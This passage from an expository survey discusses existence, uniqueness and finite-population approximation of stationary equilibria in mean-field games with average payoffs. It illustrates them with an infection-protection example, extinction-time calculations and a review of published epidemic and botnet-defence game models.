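*Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* proves existence for games in discrete time by finding the strategy and the distribution together. Let $\tau(s,a)$ be the share of the population that is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. A person who faces a constant $\tau$ has an ordinary decision process, with a best average payoff $G(\tau)$. Let $\Psi(\tau)$ contain all the long-run shares $\rho$ that satisfy

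$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, u(s,a,\tau) = G(\tau), \qquad \sum_a \rho(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} Q(s' \mid s,a,\tau)\, \rho(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $Q$ gives the transition probabilities. The second equation already appeared as a constraint in the linear program for a best response.

Both equations are linear in $\rho$, so $\Psi(\tau)$ is convex. Convexity was harder to obtain in a finite unichain game because the proof mixed the probabilities in two strategies. Here the proof mixes shares of time, which corresponds to part of the population following one strategy and the rest following another. If $G$ is continuous, a fixed-point theorem gives a $\tau^*$ in $\Psi(\tau^*)$. The first equation then makes the population's behaviour optimal, and the second makes the distribution reproduce itself. The strategy follows from $\tau^*$ as in the linear program.

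To make $G$ continuous, the theorem assumes that a person's states divide into two groups, which stay the same whatever the rest of the population does. States in the first group are transient under every strategy. Within the second group, a person may choose to stay in one state, but always has some strategy that can lead from any state to any other, regardless of what other people do.

The example above narrowly fails this condition, because nobody can fall ill when $y = 0$. Adding a small rate $\varepsilon$ of infection from outside the population satisfies the condition and also removes the disease-free equilibrium. The equilibrium infected share is then $(0.176 - \varepsilon)/2$ for $\varepsilon$ below 0.176, and it tends to 8.8% as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero.

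If the condition fails, there may be no stationary equilibrium. The same paper gives an example with three states, in which a person earns 2 per period in state 1, 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3. People have a choice only in state 1, where action 1 sometimes takes them to state 2 for a while and action 0 never does. People also move between states 1 and 3, but this movement stops if at least a quarter of the population is in state 1 and using action 1.

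If at least a quarter of the population is in state 1 using action 1, that state is safe and gives the highest payoff. Everyone in it then prefers action 0, so nobody uses action 1. If the share is below a quarter, people in state 1 risk falling into state 3, so they do better by spending some time in state 2, where that can't happen. Everyone then prefers action 1, which leaves a third of the population in state 1 using it. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

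### When there is only one

With outside infection, the infection example has only one equilibrium, because more protection means less infection, and less infection means less reason to use protection. A condition by Lasry and Lions captures a similar effect in games where other people influence a person's costs. If $F(s,\mu)$ is the part of the cost that depends on the population, it requires

$$\sum_s \big(F(s,\mu) - F(s,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(s) - \nu(s)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all distributions } \mu \text{ and } \nu .$$

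Roughly, the condition is that each state becomes less rewarding as more people occupy it. For example, it holds if people choose between two towns and the cost of living in each rises with its share of the population. It fails if people prefer the town where most others live, in which case there may be one equilibrium for each town.

*Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games* (Cohen and Zell, 2024) uses this condition for continuous-time games with average costs. Each person chooses the rates at which they move between a finite number of states, and every rate must lie between two positive limits. An equilibrium exists if $F$ is smooth enough and each person always has a single best choice of rates that varies smoothly with $h$. The equilibrium is unique if $F$ also satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition and the cost of choosing rates is suitably curved.

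### How well it describes a finite game

Cohen and Zell also prove that if all $n$ players in a finite game use the mean-field strategy, no player can lower their long-run average cost by more than $C/\sqrt n$ by switching strategies, where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many players. The square root comes from random variation in the population. If each person is ill with probability 8.8%, independently of the others, the share who are ill typically differs from 8.8% by about 2.8 percentage points among 100 people and by about 0.28 among 10,000.

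This result doesn't need the Lasry–Lions condition. With that condition and some further smoothness, players can respond to the actual distribution instead of the predicted one, and their strategies still form an approximate equilibrium. In a numerical example, responding to the actual distribution lowered the players' costs.

A different question is whether exact equilibria of finite games approach the mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows. *Mean Field Games with Ergodic cost for Discrete Time Markov Processes* (2015) proves that they do in its model, but under a weaker definition of Nash equilibrium than the usual one. Cohen and Zell describe the question as open for their model. They also cite an example by Cardaliaguet and Rainer in which players can base their actions on the history. In that example, the mean-field game has only one equilibrium, but equilibria of the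 finite games have several limits.

Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010, *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*) study games with discounted payoffs. They give conditions under which a stationary equilibrium exists and approximates large finite games, even if the states are unbounded. These conditions prevent any single player from becoming dominant. They also assume that random events affect each player separately, which rules out shocks that hit everybody at once, such as a change in the weather.

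Cohen and Zell's theorem doesn't cover the spread of an infection, because players in their model affect one another's costs but not one another's transition rates. They also put a positive lower limit on every rate, which excludes absorbing states, and a finite population with no outside source of infection has such a state.

### Two limits that disagree

Suppose $N$ people start with half of them ill, nobody uses protection, and each healthy person falls ill at rate 2 times the share of people who are ill. Let $C_N(T)$ be the expected average cost per person over $T$ units of time. Then

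$$\lim_{N \to \infty} C_N(T) = \tfrac12 \;\text{ for every } T, \qquad \lim_{T \to \infty} C_N(T) = 0 \;\text{ for every } N .$$

In the mean-field game, the population goes to infinity before time does, so random variation disappears over any fixed period and half of the population stays ill. In a finite game, the population stays fixed as time goes to infinity, and eventually everyone happens to be healthy at once. The disease is then gone, and the long-run average cost tends to zero.

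Nobody ever using protection is therefore an equilibrium of the finite game, however large $N$ is. The mean-field profile, in which 41.2% of players use it permanently, isn't even an approximate equilibrium, because each of those players could save 0.15 per unit of time by stopping, and that saving doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

The two limits disagree because the disease can take an extremely long time to disappear. If an illness lasts five days on average and nobody uses protection, the expected times are:

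| People | Average illnesses until extinction | In calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.9 | 64 days |
| 20 | 68 | 11 months |
| 50 | 12,200 | 167 years |
| 100 | 128 million | 1.75 million years |

The middle column measures time in average lengths of an illness. When $i$ people are ill, new infections occur at rate $2i(N-i)/N$ and recoveries at rate $i$, so infections outnumber recoveries by a factor of $2(1-i/N)$ whenever fewer than half are ill. To die out, the disease has to fall from about $N/2$ cases to none against this pressure. Multiplying the factors for all the steps gives approximately

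$$\exp\Big( N \int_0^{1/2} \ln\big(2(1-x)\big)\, dx \Big) = e^{(\ln 2 - 1/2)N} \approx e^{0.193N},$$

so ten more people make the wait nearly seven times as long.

This exponential growth occurs only above the epidemic threshold, where one ill person in a healthy population infects more than one other person on average. Below the threshold, the time to extinction grows like the logarithm of $N$.

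With equilibrium protection, one ill person infects about 1.18 others, which is just above the threshold of 1. In a population of 1,000, the disease then takes roughly 7,000 times the average length of an illness, or about 95 years, to die out. In a population of 10,000, it takes about $10^{32}$ times the average length of an illness.

A modeller can choose between the limits by comparing how quickly the infection level settles, how far ahead people care about, and how long the disease is likely to last. At the mean-field equilibrium, a small disturbance in the infected share shrinks by about two thirds in 28 days. If 1,000 people care about the next ten years, the infection level has plenty of time to settle and the disease is unlikely to disappear, so the mean-field equilibrium is a good description. It isn't a good description for 20 people, because the disease probably disappears within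 a year or two.

### Averaging only while the disease lasts

One way to keep a finite population and still get a useful average is to count only the time before extinction. A quasi-stationary distribution $q$ gives the probability of each number of cases, on condition that the disease is still present. If the number of cases starts with these probabilities and the disease has not yet disappeared by some later date, the probabilities are the same on that date. Let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_i$ be the rates at which the number of cases rises and falls when $i$ people are ill, with $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $q_{N+1} = 0$. Then

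$$\lambda_{i-1} q_{i-1} + \mu_{i+1} q_{i+1} - (\lambda_i + \mu_i)\, q_i = -\theta q_i, \qquad \theta = \mu_1 q_1, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N .$$

These are balance equations with an extra term for the outbreaks that end. The extinction rate is $\theta$, so the expected time until the disease disappears is $1/\theta$.

Ana and Ben's house without outside infection is the smallest example. If neither uses protection, the equations reduce to $q_1^2 - 4.9q_1 + 2 = 0$, which gives $q_1 \approx 0.449$. While the disease lasts, both are ill 55% of the time, and each is ill 78% of the time. But the disease lasts only about 2.2 units of time, or 11 days, so these averages describe very little of their lives. Among 100 unprotected people, about 49 are ill on average while the disease lasts, close to the mean-field figure of 50. This average applies for more than a million years.

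A modeller can therefore define each person's payoff as the expected payoff under the quasi-stationary distribution. This leaves out the benefit of protection in helping to end the outbreak, which is a serious omission for two people. In a large population, one more person with permanent protection also shortens the wait for extinction considerably, but the wait remains too long for anyone alive to benefit. Among 100 otherwise unprotected people, for example, it falls from 1.75 million years to 900,000.

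Allowing infection from outside is often a simpler remedy, because it keeps the ordinary long-run average. Suppose that whenever everyone is healthy, a new case arrives after a year on average. Without protection, the disease is present about 30% of the time in a population of 20 and more than 99.999% of the time in a population of 100. In the larger population, the long-run average is again close to the mean-field one.

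### What published infection models average

Few infection models use a long-run average payoff. Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012), in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?*, do. In their first model, people choose how quickly to treat an infection, and the payoff is the share of time they spend healthy. One strain of the infection responds to antibiotics and the other is resistant. A single person takes the rates of catching the two strains, $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_r$, as constant. If both infections clear up at rate $\gamma$ without treatment, people treat the first strain at rate $r$, and treatment produces resistance with probability $p$, the person is healthy for a share

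$$\Big[\, 1 + \frac{\lambda_r}{\gamma} + \frac{\lambda_s(\gamma + pr)}{\gamma(\gamma + r)} \Big]^{-1}$$

of the time. This rises with $r$ whenever $p$ is below 1 and the first strain is still around, so each person wants more treatment.

More treatment doesn't hurt the population in this model either. Suppose the transmission rates are 2 for the first strain and 1.5 for the resistant one, and $\gamma = 1$. Without treatment, half of the population is healthy. As the common treatment rate rises to 1/3, the healthy share rises to two thirds, and only the resistant strain is left. Porco and colleagues find that individual and social interests can conflict in some situations but not in others. Their second model adds a mild stage before severe disease, and its payoff is the share of time without severe disease.

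Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan also use a long-run average. In their model, computer owners can switch a defence system on or off. The system costs $k_D$ per unit of time, and owners lose $k_I$ per unit of time while their computer is infected. Infections come from other computers and from a hacker's direct attacks, which act like outside infection. An unprotected owner who faces a total infection rate $b$ and a recovery rate $q$ loses $k_I b/(b+q)$ per unit of time on average, the formula that gave the 15% in the earlier example. When owners can switch very quickly, Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan solve the model completely and find the parameter values at which the number of equilibria changes.

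They consider only equilibria in which every owner strictly prefers one action in each state. This excludes the equilibrium with 41.2% protection, where people are indifferent. Without direct attacks and with perfect protection, the only equilibrium left in that example is the unstable one without disease. In *Corruption and botnet defense*, Kolokoltsov and Malafeyev (2018) extend the model to any number of defence systems, but mostly with discounted costs. They also construct solutions that change over time and stay close to a stationary one.

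In many other models people are myopic, which means that they consider only their current payoff. Satapathi and Hota (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics*, study a network in which people have different numbers of contacts. A healthy person with $d$ contacts uses protection if

$$\Theta > \frac{c}{L(1-\alpha)\,d},$$

where $\Theta$ is the chance that a contact passes on the infection, $c$ is the cost of protection, $L$ is the loss from falling ill, and $\alpha$ is the share of the risk that remains with protection. Someone with ten contacts therefore starts using protection at a fifth of the infection level that someone with two contacts would tolerate.

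*Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* models two virus strains without a network, but its players are also myopic. If the more contagious strain can mutate into the other but not the reverse, both survive at low mutation rates, and the more contagious one disappears at high rates. If mutation goes only the other way, the strains can't coexist.

The players in Eksin et al. are also myopic, but their network is finite and the disease can die out permanently. The analysis therefore concerns how far an outbreak spreads at first, which would not affect a long-run average. Karmakar, Podder and colleagues (2023), in *The Spread of an Epidemic*, also consider a finite population, but nobody recovers, so the number of infected people never falls and eventually stops changing.

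With discounting, people look ahead but give less weight to later periods. Hota, Maitra and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks*, model such people choosing between social activity, testing and vaccination, and prove that a stationary equilibrium exists. In their model, recovery brings permanent immunity and no new people enter the population, so nobody can be infected in a stationary state. The equilibrium is therefore little guide to behaviour during an outbreak, which they study by simulation. They find that making vaccination cheaper without increasing the supply can raise the peak of infection, because people try to get vaccinated instead of tested.

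In Xu (2016), *Stochastic Epidemic Networks with Strategic Link Formation*, people discount future payoffs and choose how many links to form as if the infected share had already reached a conjectured steady state. In equilibrium, the share must converge to that level from any positive starting point, which rules out an unstable disease-free equilibrium. The model's infection rates imply that the infection dies out if an ill person would infect fewer than one other on average even when everyone forms as many links as they would without any risk. This contradicts Xu's conclusion that the infection never dies out, however slowly it spreads.

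In *Epidemic population games and evolutionary dynamics* (Martins, Certório and La, 2023), a planner pays people to behave more safely, and they gradually switch to options with higher current payoffs. The only long-run limit is on the planner's spending.

| Model | What people care about | Population | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porco and colleagues | Share of time healthy, or without severe disease | Large | When individual and social interests conflict |
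| Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan | Long-run average cost | Infinite | All stable equilibria without indifference, for fast switching |
| Satapathi and Hota | Current payoff | Large network | Existence and uniqueness of an equilibrium with infection |
| Eksin et al. | Current payoff | Finite network | Upper bounds on early spread |
| Karmakar and colleagues | Current payoff | Finite | Long-run number of infections and behaviour |
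| Hota and colleagues | Discounted payoff | Infinite | Existence of a stationary equilibrium |
| Xu | Discounted payoff at a conjectured infection level | Infinite | Persistence of the infection |
| Martins and colleagues | Current payoff, through gradual switching | Large | Incentives that lead to the lowest lasting infection level within a budget |

In a stationary state, a myopic model can give the same answer as a long-run average if the modeller chooses the loss $L$ correctly. In the example with a transmission rate of 2, the correct loss is $h(\text{ill}) - h(\text{healthy}) = 0.85$. An illness lasts one unit of time and lowers the payoff by 1 per unit, but someone who is ill avoids the loss of 0.15 from protection during that time. Setting $L = 1$ may seem natural, but it ignores this saving. Myopic people are then indifferent when $2y = 0.15$, which gives an infected share of 7.5%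 instead of 8.8%. When the infection level is still changing, no fixed $L$ is correct in general, because the loss from falling ill today also depends on how risky it will be to be healthy later.
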